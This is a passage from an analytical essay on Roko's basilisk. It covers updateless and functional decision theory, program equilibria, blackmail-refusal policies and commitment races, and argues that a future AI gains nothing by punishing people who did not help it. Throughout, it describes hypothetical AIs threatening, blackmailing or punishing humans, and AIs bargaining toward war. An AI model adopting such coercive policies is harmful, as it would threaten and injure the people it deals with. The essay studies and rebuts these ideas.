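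Parfit concluded that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. The threat-ignorer benefits from having the disposition, and the acts that come from it may be unwelcome side effects. The same is true of a useful disposition to carry out threats, so the benefits of being a threat-fulfiller don't give anyone a good reason to set off the bomb.

Lewis and Parfit seem to be right about this, but a worried reader may care less about whether punishment would be rational than about whether it would happen. A true threat-fulfiller would set off the bomb anyway, so it matters how an AI would become one. The man on the island had someone to intimidate when he became a threat-fulfiller, but an AI that comes into existence after people have chosen has nothing to gain from them by becoming one. If its builders had given it this disposition, its other goals would give it a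 reason to remove the disposition, though the builders might have made that impossible.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

With an ordinary commitment, someone has to bind the AI before people choose. An AI that used updateless decision theory (UDT) wouldn't need this, because it would follow the policy that would have been best from the outset, even if it didn't exist then.

A puzzle called the counterfactual mugging illustrates the difference. In the version in *The Hour I First Believed*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, God tells you that yesterday he decided to toss a coin today. If it landed heads, he would ask you for $5. If it landed tails, he would give you $1,000,000, but only if he predicted that you would have paid the $5 after heads. His predictions are always right. The coin has landed heads, so he is asking you for the $5.

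Most people aren't tempted to pay, because the coin has already landed and they can no longer win the million. They are updating, which means treating what they have learned as fixed and considering only the possibilities that remain. An updateless agent instead follows the policy that would have been best before the toss. With a fair coin, paying earns an average of $499,997.50 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5), while refusing earns nothing. The updateless agent therefore pays, even though it knows it will get nothing back. According to the post, if you were designing an AI, you would probably want it to pay.

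A person's decision about whether to help the basilisk can take the place of the coin toss. An AI that updates on her refusal can no longer gain from the possibility that she would have helped, so it compares 60 with 59 and leaves her alone. This is true even if it believes in acausal influence, as long as it treats her refusal as settled. An updateless AI compares the policies as they would have looked before she chose. If a policy of punishing refusers would have made her more likely to help, the AI might punish her after she has refused, much as a government might stick to the plan that looked best at the outset even after people have built houses on the flood plain.

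The counterfactual mugging makes the basilisk look stronger than it is. In the mugging, God predicts perfectly and the coin lands by chance. With the basilisk, a person is guessing about a machine that nobody has built, and she can choose how she responds to threats.

### When would the policy pay?

Let q1 be the chance that a person helps if the AI's policy is to punish people who refuse, and q0 the chance that she helps if its policy is to punish no one. Her help raises the AI's utility by G, and punishing her lowers it by c.

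If the AI leaves everyone alone, it gains q0 × G on average from each person. If it punishes people who refuse, it gains q1 × G from their help but has to pay c whenever someone refuses anyway, which happens with probability 1 − q1. The policy of punishing is therefore better only if

(q1 − q0)G > (1 − q1)c

The left side is the value of the extra help the policy produces, and the right side is the AI's average loss from carrying it out. In the game, G is 40 and c is 1. Suppose 10 percent of people would help even if the AI's policy were to leave everyone alone, so q0 is 0.10.

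| Chance of helping under a policy of punishing (q1) | Average gain if the AI punishes refusers | Average gain if it leaves everyone alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.10 | 4.00 |
| 0.12 | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| 0.13 | 4.33 | 4.00 |
| 0.50 | 19.50 | 4.00 |

The two policies do equally well when q1 is about 0.122, so the policy of punishing has to raise the chance of helping by only about 2.2 percentage points. If punishing someone took a hundredth of the resources, about 0.02 percentage points would be enough. For an updateless AI, the objection that punishment wastes resources is therefore weak if the policy has even a small influence on people.

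If the policy has no influence, q1 equals q0 and the left side of the condition is zero. The right side is still positive, because some people refuse and punishing them takes resources. The AI therefore does better to punish no one, however few resources punishment takes and however much the AI values people's help. If the policy makes people less likely to help, for example because they decide to fight the AI, punishing is even worse for the AI.

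Both q1 and q0 depend on the AI's real policy, so q1 is not the chance that someone helps if she believes the threat. Suppose 100 people read about the basilisk and ten are frightened into donating. If they would have read the same words and felt the same fear whatever the AI's real policy was, then q1 and q0 are both 0.10. The AI gets the ten donations either way and gains nothing by punishing the other 90 people. So the fact that the basilisk frightens some people doesn't show that an AI would have a reason to carry out the threat. It would have one only if people's choices tracked its real policy, which requires them to know a good deal about it, and if they were willing to give in.

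*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* proposes that the AI punish people in only a few universes. This doesn't help an AI that follows CDT, but it could help an updateless one. If the AI punishes refusers in 2 percent of worlds, the average loss per refusal falls from 1 to 0.02. To be worthwhile, the policy then has to raise the chance that a person helps by only about 0.045 percentage points.

But punishing in a smaller share of worlds also weakens the threat. In the game, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 is an average loss of 0.001, so the punishment would have to be more than 10,000 times worse to outweigh what the person would lose by helping. She also has to distinguish an AI that punishes very rarely from one that never punishes, which is harder than spotting one that always does. If she can't tell them apart, q1 equals q0 and punishing isn't worth even the reduced loss to the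 AI.

### Would an advanced AI be updateless?

Some people expect a superintelligence to adopt a logical decision theory whatever its goals are, just as they expect it to want energy and raw materials. Things that are useful for almost any goal are called "instrumentally convergent". *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* quotes a LessWrong user, Tailcalled, who objected that acausal reasoning isn't convergent in the way the basilisk needs. Tailcalled wrote that an AI that starts with CDT may have reason to turn itself into one that makes acausal deals, but "the convergence only extends to deals that start in the future".

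For example, suppose an AI that follows CDT expects to face Newcomb's problem next month. If the predictor will examine its program next week, the AI can rewrite itself today so that it will take only the opaque box. This will cause the predictor to put in the million dollars, so the AI has an ordinary causal reason to rewrite itself. If the predictor examined the program last week, rewriting it today can't change what is in the box. The people who decided whether to help create the basilisk are like the predictor who looked last week, because they made their predictions before the AI could change itself. An AI that rewrote itself for causal reasons might become reliable at keeping promises to people it met afterwards, but it would still have no reason to punish non-helpers.

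The post's author replies that Tailcalled is right only if convergence means being useful through ordinary causes. In Newcomb's problem, the same decision process determines both the choice and the prediction, so the author regards that process as a logical cause of both. In the same way, a class of possible AIs might benefit from a policy of punishing, because more universes would then contain one of them. In the original exchange, the author also suggested that an AI might already have learned timeless decision theory by the time it became superintelligent. Tailcalled answered that learning about a theory doesn't mean adopting it.

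I think Tailcalled has the better argument about an AI that starts with CDT. The AI may exist in more universes because people predicted its policy, but that gives it a reason to punish them only if it already counts acausal benefits, which it doesn't. But an AI might start with some other decision theory. Tailcalled granted that there could be highly effective AIs that reason as the author describes and approve of their own reasoning, and denied only that an AI would reason this way by default, without someone building it in.

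A designer might build an AI that would pay in the counterfactual mugging. If she only wants good results from now on, she has no reason to make it respond to predictions that people made before she began her work. She would want its policy to take account of people who can still be influenced, and she can't influence someone who refused to donate ten years earlier. But a designer who thought that UDT was simply the correct theory might build an AI that also responded to those earlier predictions, and so might one who made a mistake. The dispute about convergence doesn't rule this out.

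It is also unclear how much of its knowledge an updateless AI should disregard. The condition for punishing assumes that the AI sets aside its knowledge of whether the person helped, but still knows that it is the AI and that she is the one who might suffer. It could set aside that knowledge too. *The Hour I First Believed* applies the counterfactual mugging to a poor man who asks a rich man for money. The poor man says that, before either of them knew who would be rich, he resolved to give if he became rich, provided the other would have done the same. If the rich man reasons as he would have before he knew his position, he has a reason to give.

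An AI that reasoned like this about non-helpers would consider that it might have been the person facing punishment. Suppose the policy raises the chance of helping from 0.10 to 0.50. The AI gains 15.5 on average for each person, but each person's average loss rises from 1 to 505. If the points measure the same thing for both of them, and the AI gives itself an even chance of having been either one, the policy does far more harm than good. But UDT alone doesn't require an AI to set aside this much of what it knows. An AI that set aside only its knowledge of the person's choice could still have a reason to punish her.

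## Can anyone today know enough about a future AI to be threatened by it?

An updateless AI has a reason to punish non-helpers only if its policy affects who helps. In his second objection, from the same 2014 Reddit thread as his first, Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows enough about a future AI for its policy to affect this. He thinks this obstacle remains even if causal decision theory (CDT) is wrong, and that nobody on Earth, himself included, could set themselves up to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

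Newcomb's problem helps explain why a different decision theory doesn't remove the obstacle. With $1 million and $1,000 at stake, taking only the opaque box pays better on average if the being predicts correctly more than 50.05 percent of the time, which is barely better than chance. But if the being ignores you and tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box, your choice is unrelated to what it does, and someone who follows a logical decision theory takes both boxes, just as a follower of CDT would.

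In Newcomb's problem, a very accurate predictor forecasts an ordinary person's choice. In the basilisk argument, an ordinary person has to predict the choice of a superintelligence that nobody has built. If her prediction is no more connected to the AI's policy than the coin toss is to your choice in Newcomb's problem, the AI has no more reason to punish her than you have to leave the $1,000 behind.

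### Alice reads Bob's program

Alice lives earlier than Bob but can read his program. If Bob follows CDT, she has nothing to fear from him. Suppose instead that he follows a logical decision theory, and that his program does things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Suppose also that she is certain someone will run this program one day.

Alice works through the program, sees what it will do if she pays and if she refuses, and decides that paying is the lesser evil. When Bob runs, he can infer that she had his exact program. If it hadn't punished refusal, she would have seen that and kept her money. His policy therefore made a difference to what she did, although he didn't exist at the time. If Bob's decision theory counts differences of this kind, he has a reason to follow the policy.

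Now suppose Alice has no program to read. She has only heard that something like Bob may exist one day, and she has to guess what it would do. In the two-move game, she helps if she thinks the chance of punishment is above 1 percent. The AI's payoffs are then as follows.

| What the person does | AI gets if its policy is to punish | AI gets if its policy is to leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the program and helps only if it would punish her | 100 | 60 |
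| Guesses a 5 percent chance of punishment and helps | 100 | 100 |
| Guesses a 0.5 percent chance and does nothing | 59 | 60 |

Punishing benefits the AI only when the person can read its program. If she can only guess what the program will do and she helps, the AI gets 100 points whatever its policy is. If she guesses and refuses, punishing her leaves the AI 1 point worse off. So someone who has already given money out of fear has not given any AI a reason to punish people.

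The AI would do best if people helped it out of fear and it then avoided the trouble of punishing anyone. Yudkowsky compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which a selfish player does best when he defects and the other player cooperates in the mistaken belief that he will too. To rule this out, the other player needs to know a great deal about him. For the basilisk, "defecting" means not torturing anyone. Two AIs that knew each other well and badly wanted to cooperate might acquire that knowledge. But Yudkowsky asked why a person would work to learn so much about a blackmailer just to give it a reason to carry out its threat.

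### What programs need to know about each other

Game theorists have worked out several ways for agents to influence each other by reading each other's programs. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined two computer users deciding whether to open their disk space to the public. Each would most like to keep his own closed while the other opens his, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each user submits a program that decides for him and can read the other program's text. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both users submit it, both cooperate. If one user switches to a different program, the other's program defects, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

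He also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any possible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as they could secure if the others were trying to minimize their payoff. The programs punish any player whose program differs from the agreed one, so open programs can support threats as well as promises. In the game with the AI, this condition holds when the person helps, because she gets −10 and could do no better against an AI that was determined to punish refusals. It also holds when she does nothing and the AI leaves her alone, because the AI could get no more than 60 from someone determined to refuse. So the threat might or might not work, even if each could read the other completely.

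Tennenholtz's program is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if someone adds an irrelevant comment to one copy, the other copy will defect against it.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, 2014) presents a sturdier method. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's program and looks for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. Roughly, if a system of mathematics can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then the statement is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

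If there were a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each program would find a proof that its opponent cooperates, and so both would cooperate. The system can prove this from how the programs work. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate, so each FairBot finds the proof it needs. The two programs can be in different programming languages, but each must have the other's complete and genuine program and enough computing power to search for the proof.

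Programs can also predict each other by simulation. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that run their opponents' programs to see what they do. This is less fragile than comparing texts, since two programs that act alike get the same treatment, but it requires having the opponent's program.

A person thinking about the basilisk doesn't have the AI's program, doesn't know who will build it or what they will want it to do, and can't run a superintelligence in her head. Barasz and colleagues wrote that their results have no direct implications for dealings among human beings, whose ability to read each other bears "only the slightest analogy" to what the programs in the paper do. She has even less to go on with a future AI than with another person, who belongs to her own species and whose face she can watch.

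Having the AI's program might not be enough, either. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma after receiving each other's code. Analyzing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models have since become good at this kind of task. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it. But the opponent's code was available before play began. People today don't have a future AI's code, so better tools for analyzing code don't help them.

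### What if she knows only a little?

A defender of the basilisk can fairly object that knowledge comes in degrees. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each program gets only partial information about its opponent. For example, a program might know that both belong to the same family of AI models, but not what the other will do. In the paper's experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more information made more cooperation possible. So an AI's policy might influence a person even if she hasn't read every line of its program.

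But the information has to vary with what the AI would do. Duclaux and colleagues show that if a program receives the same information whatever its opponent is like, choosing a program is no different from choosing an act in the ordinary game. Even information that does vary may not help. They prove that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the possible outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. They give the example of a program tested on a fixed set of inputs, whose owner can still make it behave differently on every other input without the tester knowing.

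This theorem doesn't fit the basilisk exactly, because it requires both players to be able to make hidden changes, and the AI could find out whether a person had helped. But the AI's ability to make hidden changes is enough to undermine the threat. Suppose someone replaces a punishing AI with a lenient one that looks the same to everybody alive today. People will help or refuse exactly as before. The lenient AI does just as well as the punishing one if everyone helps, and better if anyone refuses.

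Even a tiny influence could be enough if punishing people takes almost no resources. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter recalled that someone had asked Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute whether a superintelligence could really push the chance that punishing was worthwhile below something like 1 in 10^24. Soares answered, "Flatly: yes."

A number like that is hard to justify, but the objection doesn't depend on it. A thermometer painted on a wall may happen to show the right temperature, but its reading would be the same in any weather. A prediction based on forum posts about the basilisk is similar, because people wrote those posts for their own reasons and would have written the same things if the future AI were going to be lenient. The link with the AI's policy seems to be missing altogether rather than weak. Anyone who thinks there is a weak link should be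 able to say what the person would have seen or thought differently if the AI's policy had been different.

This claim depends on how little people know today, and it might not hold for everyone forever. An engineer who understood an AI's finished design well enough to see how it would treat her would be in something like Alice's position. But she and her colleagues could still change the AI or decline to run it.

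### How much of the AI does she need to understand?

The best reply to Yudkowsky is Horosphere's LessWrong post *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*. It argues that whether a superintelligence tortures anyone depends only on a short argument about punishment, which a human can follow in full. On this view, a person who works through the argument has modeled the only part of the AI's mind that affects the decision.

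People can predict things they mostly don't understand. You can know that a calculator will show 4 when you enter 2 + 2 without knowing anything about its circuits. In the same discussion where the commenter quoted Soares, a defender of the basilisk observed that nobody can predict a top chess program's exact moves, but we can expect it to value a queen more than a pawn.

These predictions work because we know what determines the result. Anyone can test a calculator, and the rules of chess make a queen more useful than a pawn to any program designed to win. To predict the basilisk in the same way, a person would have to know that the argument about punishment determines what the AI does, and that nothing else in its program overrides it. That depends on the rest of the AI, which Horosphere says she can ignore.

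Suppose two versions of Bob contain the same short routine, which works through the basilisk argument and returns the answer "punish". In the first version, the next line of the program carries out the punishment. In the second, the next line uses the answer to estimate how many people the argument frightened, and Bob punishes no one. Alice understands the routine perfectly, but she can't tell which Bob she will get. The second Bob receives the same donations as the first without using any resources on punishment.

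Horosphere anticipates this by considering an AI that thinks the argument through in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of its mind, and then ignores the result. The post argues that, under a logical decision theory, the same reasoning determines both what the person should conclude and what the AI should do. If the AI can correctly discard the argument, the person must have been wrong to think it sound.

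That seems right, but it doesn't show that the threat works, because the person may well have been wrong. The argument is sound only if a policy of punishing would have made more people help. That requires people's conclusions to depend on what the AI eventually does, which the reply was supposed to establish.

A defender could point out that FairBot's reasoning looks just as circular and still works. It works because Löb's theorem can be applied to a premise that anyone can confirm by reading the FairBots' programs, namely that each will cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will. The corresponding premise about the basilisk is that it will punish a person if she concludes that it will. Nobody can read a program to confirm that, and an AI that does best when people fear it without having to punish them would prefer the premise to be false.

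Another, older argument is that two rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision. Barasz and colleagues quote a version that compares them to two good students given the same sum. They add that the idea is controversial when the players know only that they have similar abilities. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that the literature on Newcomb's problem mostly concerns exact copies and discusses other agents only informally.

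The person and the AI aren't exact copies, and they are doing different calculations. She is trying to predict what an unknown machine would do, while the AI is deciding what to do given everything it knows, including that she was guessing. The 2016 survey showed that people who consider the argument disagree about whether it is correct, and it is hard to see why any of them would have answered differently if some future AI had a different policy.

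### Is it dangerous to think about the basilisk?

When Yudkowsky rebuked Roko in 2010, he told readers not to think about distant blackmailers "in sufficient detail", saying that only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out its threats. This can make reading or worrying about the basilisk sound dangerous in itself. Horosphere has avoided working through the argument for particular possible worlds, partly for fear of becoming "more deeply entangled".

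But adding detail doesn't make a person's thoughts depend on the real AI, which is what would matter. Someone could spend years imagining the basilisk's plans, and it would still be a machine they had made up. In 2010, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such blackmailers knew enough for it to matter, and he wasn't sure that he did himself. By 2014 he was saying that nobody did. If he is right, the advice warns people against something they can't do, and worried readers don't need to monitor their thoughts or wonder whether they have already gone too far. They may still want to spend less time on the subject because it is upsetting.

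The advice makes more sense for powerful AIs, which might one day be able to model such minds. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about alien civilizations at all, because it might otherwise simulate a hostile superintelligence that blackmails it or breaks out. According to the page, this is no danger to an agent that can't model such a mind, as people can't now. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* disputes the advice even for AIs. It argues that making an AI resist this kind of manipulation would be easier than stopping it from thinking about such minds, and describes how an AI might notice a strange block in its own thinking.

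Yudkowsky also said in 2014 that there were other obstacles to the basilisk, which he was keeping to himself in case the one he had described had a flaw. He thinks experts shouldn't explain in public why a dangerous-sounding idea fails, because somebody might use the explanation to repair it. Horosphere finds it plausible that he has further arguments, but suggests he may only be trying to reassure people. Nobody else can check unpublished arguments, so they can't count against the basilisk. His silence isn't evidence for it either, because he would have the same reason to keep quiet whether the arguments were strong or weak.

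## Does refusing to give in take away the reason to threaten?

People today can't see a future AI's policy, so it can't influence them. But even someone who could see it, as Alice could when she read Bob's program, might refuse to give in. If Bob then hurts her, he uses up resources and gains nothing, so he would do better to leave her alone. If he can tell in advance that she never gives in, he has no reason to threaten her.

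Someone who ignores threats is just as likely to help whether the AI's policy is to punish refusers or to leave everyone alone, so q1 equals q0 in the condition for punishing. The AI therefore does better not to punish her.

Yudkowsky had this answer in mind when he rebuked Roko in 2010. He wrote that there was an obvious equilibrium in which people "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail", though he admitted nobody had yet proved it formally.

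A person can remove the reason to threaten her even if she would occasionally give in. In the two-move game, the AI gains 40 if she helps and loses 1 if it punishes her. If she would never help without the threat, threatening her benefits the AI only if she would give in more than once in 41 times. She has to refuse more reliably if punishing her takes fewer resources. If it took a hundredth as much, the threat would benefit the AI if she gave in more than about once in 4,000 times.

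### The blackmailer's program

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish the information, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the victim can stop it, and only by sending her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts people perfectly, and because publication would hurt her too, she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim then gets a letter saying that the program is running.

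A victim who follows causal decision theory (CDT) pays. The program is already running, so he can lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. The blackmailer sent the letter because she knows he reasons like this. Before she made her prediction, he would gladly have paid for a way to bind himself to refuse, but it is too late once he has the letter.

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave each possible answer to such a letter. If the answer is "pay", the blackmailer predicts this, sends the letter and collects $1,000. If the answer is "refuse", she predicts that and never starts the program. Refusing is better, so the agent refuses even after receiving the letter.

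A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends a letter to someone who would refuse to pay, so Yudkowsky and Soares also consider one who sometimes mistakes a refuser for someone who will pay.

| How often she mistakes a refuser for a payer | Average loss for someone who pays | Average loss for someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.09 percent of the time | $1,000 | $900 |
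| 0.11 percent of the time | $1,000 | $1,100 |

At the lower error rate, the FDT agent still refuses, even if it is one of the unlucky few who get a letter and lose $1,000,000. At the higher rate, it pays. (The paper gives this rate as 0.011 percent, which must be a slip, since the two losses are equal at 0.1 percent.)

Under FDT, then, an agent refuses a threat only if the chance of a mistaken threat is smaller than the payment divided by the threatened harm. With the basilisk, people can imagine the harm to be as large as they like, and a large enough harm makes even a tiny chance of a mistake seem to justify helping. Refusing takes away the AI's reason to punish, but neither refusing nor helping can guarantee that no AI will ever punish someone by mistake or for no reason.

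The basilisk also has less to lose than this blackmailer. At an error rate of 0.09 percent, she loses an average of $900 on each refuser and gains $1,000 from each person who pays, so she profits only if more than about 47 percent of her targets pay. For the AI in the game, the corresponding figure is 2.4 percent, because punishing someone barely affects it. The mechanical case therefore makes refusal look like a stronger deterrent than it would be against a machine that loses little by punishing people.

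### Can someone decide to refuse too late?

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case in which the victim seems to decide too late. An AI has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher has written a computer virus that would cost him and the AI at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, the AI can stop it only by paying him $100 million within a day. He can predict the AI perfectly if he has its program, and he will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. If the AI follows CDT, it pays.

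A CDT agent that foresaw this could rewrite itself to refuse before the researcher got hold of its program. He would then see that the program refuses and leave it alone. In what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher already has a copy of the original program when the agent gets the chance to rewrite itself, but he hasn't yet decided whether to release the virus.

The AI should still rewrite itself, because the researcher would see from the original program that it was going to do so and would expect it to refuse. But a CDT agent assumes it can't affect the choices of the copy he is studying. If it expects the copy to leave itself unchanged, it also expects him to release the virus, and then paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. By this reasoning, learning to refuse would cost it $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million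 to avoid the change.

The AI still pays if it chooses a whole policy instead of one act at a time but treats the copy as independent. To refuse, it also has to recognize that the copy will reach the same decision as it does, which is the other main idea in the logical decision theories.

A CDT agent that improves itself thus learns to resist threats based on predictions made after it improves itself, but not on those made before. Tailcalled pointed out the same limit for acausal deals.

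A reader who heard about the basilisk before she decided to ignore it has little reason to worry that she has made a similar mistake, because nobody has a copy of her original program. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) notes that before people adopt such a policy, practically nobody has been predicting them closely enough for the delay to matter. A future AI also wouldn't have to rely on an old prediction of whether she would give in, because it could find out what she did.

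### "You are being blackmailed"

Many philosophers think refusing in these cases is a mistake. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you must pay a blackmailer $1, once, or he will reveal something that would ruin you. "Of course you should pay!" Schwarz writes. He argues that you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be, even if people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. He assumes the blackmailer is very reliable but not perfect, so even someone who refuses could be blackmailed. He also assumes you will never face anything similar again, so refusing won't protect you from later blackmailers.

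William MacAskill makes the point with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted you would take the right one. If she had predicted you would take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, and you are the last person in the universe. FDT recommends taking the left box even though you can see the bomb, because people who would do so almost always find it empty and save $100. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the better option when you know exactly what each will bring.

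One defender of FDT replied that the "you" in the story might exist only in the predictor's imagination, and that your decision determines whether the real you ever faces the choice. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version. Abram Demski argued that you can't judge a choice without considering how people come to face it. If you count everyone the predictor might have tested, taking the left box does better on average.

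Whether refusers do better depends on whom you count. Among people who have already received the blackmailer's letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Among everyone she considered blackmailing, refusers do better if she rarely makes mistakes. Schwarz accepts that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average in this larger group, but he denies that this makes their choices rational.

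He also doubts that a disposition that helps against one predictor will help against all of them. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, he imagines a demon who puts $1 million in the opaque box only for people who would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. People who would have taken one box now do worse. Similarly, some being might hurt people because they refuse blackmail. Decision theory doesn't rule this out, but ordinary blackmailers want money and have no reason to do it.

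MacAskill thinks both sides can have most of what they want. He says that refusing a particular threat may be irrational, but that it may still be best to be the sort of person who refuses. Parfit said much the same about the threat-ignorer on the desert island. The 2026 post on "commitment theory" accepts that FDT may not describe rational choice and presents it as a way of keeping commitments that it would have been good to make earlier. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, however, argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that FDT is too vague to give real recommendations and that the ones it supposedly gives are extremely implausible.

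Most of this dispute is about someone who already has the letter or can see the bomb. A person who reads about the basilisk has received no demand, and the AI that might make one doesn't exist yet. At this earlier stage, CDT also recommends becoming a refuser if she can and if the blackmailer will take it into account, because her disposition can then help cause the blackmailer's decision. So she doesn't have to accept FDT to see the point of refusing.

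A person doesn't need an unusual decision theory to stick to a policy of refusing blackmail. Schwarz points out that someone with enough pride would rather be ruined along with a blackmailer than give in. For such a person, refusing is the better option even after the threat has been made, and blackmailers who know this will look for someone else.

### What if the AI commits first?

If an AI spares people who have resolved never to give in to its threats, others have a reason to make the same resolution, and the threats stop working. So the AI might commit itself to punishing such people anyway. Anyone who knew about this commitment before making the resolution would have less reason to make it.

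Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes how this could go badly wrong. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it, because only he can then avoid the crash. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. Kokotajlo worries that advanced AIs will rush to make commitments like this before they have thought them through. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly this would have gone if she could have bound herself to the threat.

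In his account, an agent is in the weaker position if it learns about the other's commitment while it is still making up its own mind, regardless of who committed first in time. This is bad for an AI that can read another AI's program, but it favors people over the basilisk. A person deciding whether to help can't see what a future AI has committed itself to, so the commitment can't put pressure on her. The AI can see her decision, which is in effect already a commitment, so it has nothing to gain by making one of its own.

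Yudkowsky has suggested an answer for agents that do know about each other's commitments. Suppose two players can share $10 if they agree on a split, and get nothing if they don't. You think $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6 and says he has committed to accepting nothing less. Always agreeing would reward him for this, but if you never agree, you both get nothing. Yudkowsky proposes agreeing with a probability just under 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to ask for the fair amount.

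| The other player demands | You agree with a probability of | He gets on average | You get on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100 percent | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | just under 83.3 percent | just under $5.00 | about $3.33 |
| $8 | just under 62.5 percent | just under $5.00 | about $1.25 |
| $9 | just under 55.6 percent | just under $5.00 | about $0.56 |

You lose money by doing this, but he can't gain by being greedy or by committing himself earlier. If he can foresee your response, he has no reason to try to commit first.

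Under the same rule, the basilisk's fair gain from a pure threat is zero, because it offers the person nothing in return for her help. She should therefore give in so rarely that the threat gains it nothing on average, which in the game means at most once in 41 times. Never giving in is simpler, and it works even if punishing her takes almost no resources.

But the players may disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying heavily, but use different tests for it. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 10 units of energy, and the Nash AI can use no more than 5. The Nash solution gives each AI 5 units, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the Nash AI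 3.33 and its opponent 6.67. Each AI sees the other's claim as bullying, and in Kokotajlo's story such a pair ends up at war.

Yudkowsky's rule would make this less destructive. If the Nash AI thought 5 was fair and faced a demand for 6.67, it would agree just under 75 percent of the time. The deal would still collapse in the remaining quarter of cases, even though both sides thought they were being reasonable. Critics also point out that the other side can check which idea of fairness you use and punish you for it. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid this problem, but his critics see no guarantee that they will.

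Researchers are still working on the problem. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off however the bargaining goes. For example, two AIs on the brink of war might agree to simulate the war and divide the territory according to the result. The loser would get no less than by fighting, and neither side would suffer the damage of a real war.

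These are serious questions about how powerful AIs will treat one another, but they matter less for the basilisk because a person alive today isn't negotiating with it.

### Telling a threat from an offer

The rule "accept trades and refuse blackmail" is useful only to someone who can tell the two apart. The usual way is to compare each proposal with a baseline, which is what the other side would do if it had no hope of influencing you. Accepting a trade leaves you better off than the baseline, while giving in to blackmail still leaves you worse off than the baseline.

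In the baseline of the two-move game, the person does nothing and the AI leaves her alone, so she gets 0 and the AI gets 60. If she gives in to the threat, she gets −10, which is worse for her than the baseline, so this is blackmail. Suppose the AI instead promised her a reward worth 20 to her, and providing it would lower the AI's own payoff by 20. If she helped and the AI kept its promise, she would get 10 and the AI would get 80. Both would do better than in the baseline, so this would be a trade, although an AI that followed CDT would have no more reason to reward her afterwards than to punish her.

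The baseline isn't always this clear. Suppose a factory offers to stop dumping waste in a river if the people downstream pay it. If the factory dumps there because it's the cheapest way to get rid of the waste, the people are buying something it would not otherwise have given them. If it started dumping only because it hoped they would pay, the offer is blackmail. The waste and the price may be the same in both cases, and the people downstream may have no way to find out the factory's motive.

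Roko's post raises a similar question. He suggested that an AI might let generous donors enjoy a world of plenty and leave out some of those who gave less. This is a punishment for those left out if the AI would otherwise have shared that world with everyone, and a reward for the donors if it would otherwise have shared it with no one. A person who refuses all blackmail and accepts all good trades would have to know what the AI would otherwise have done.

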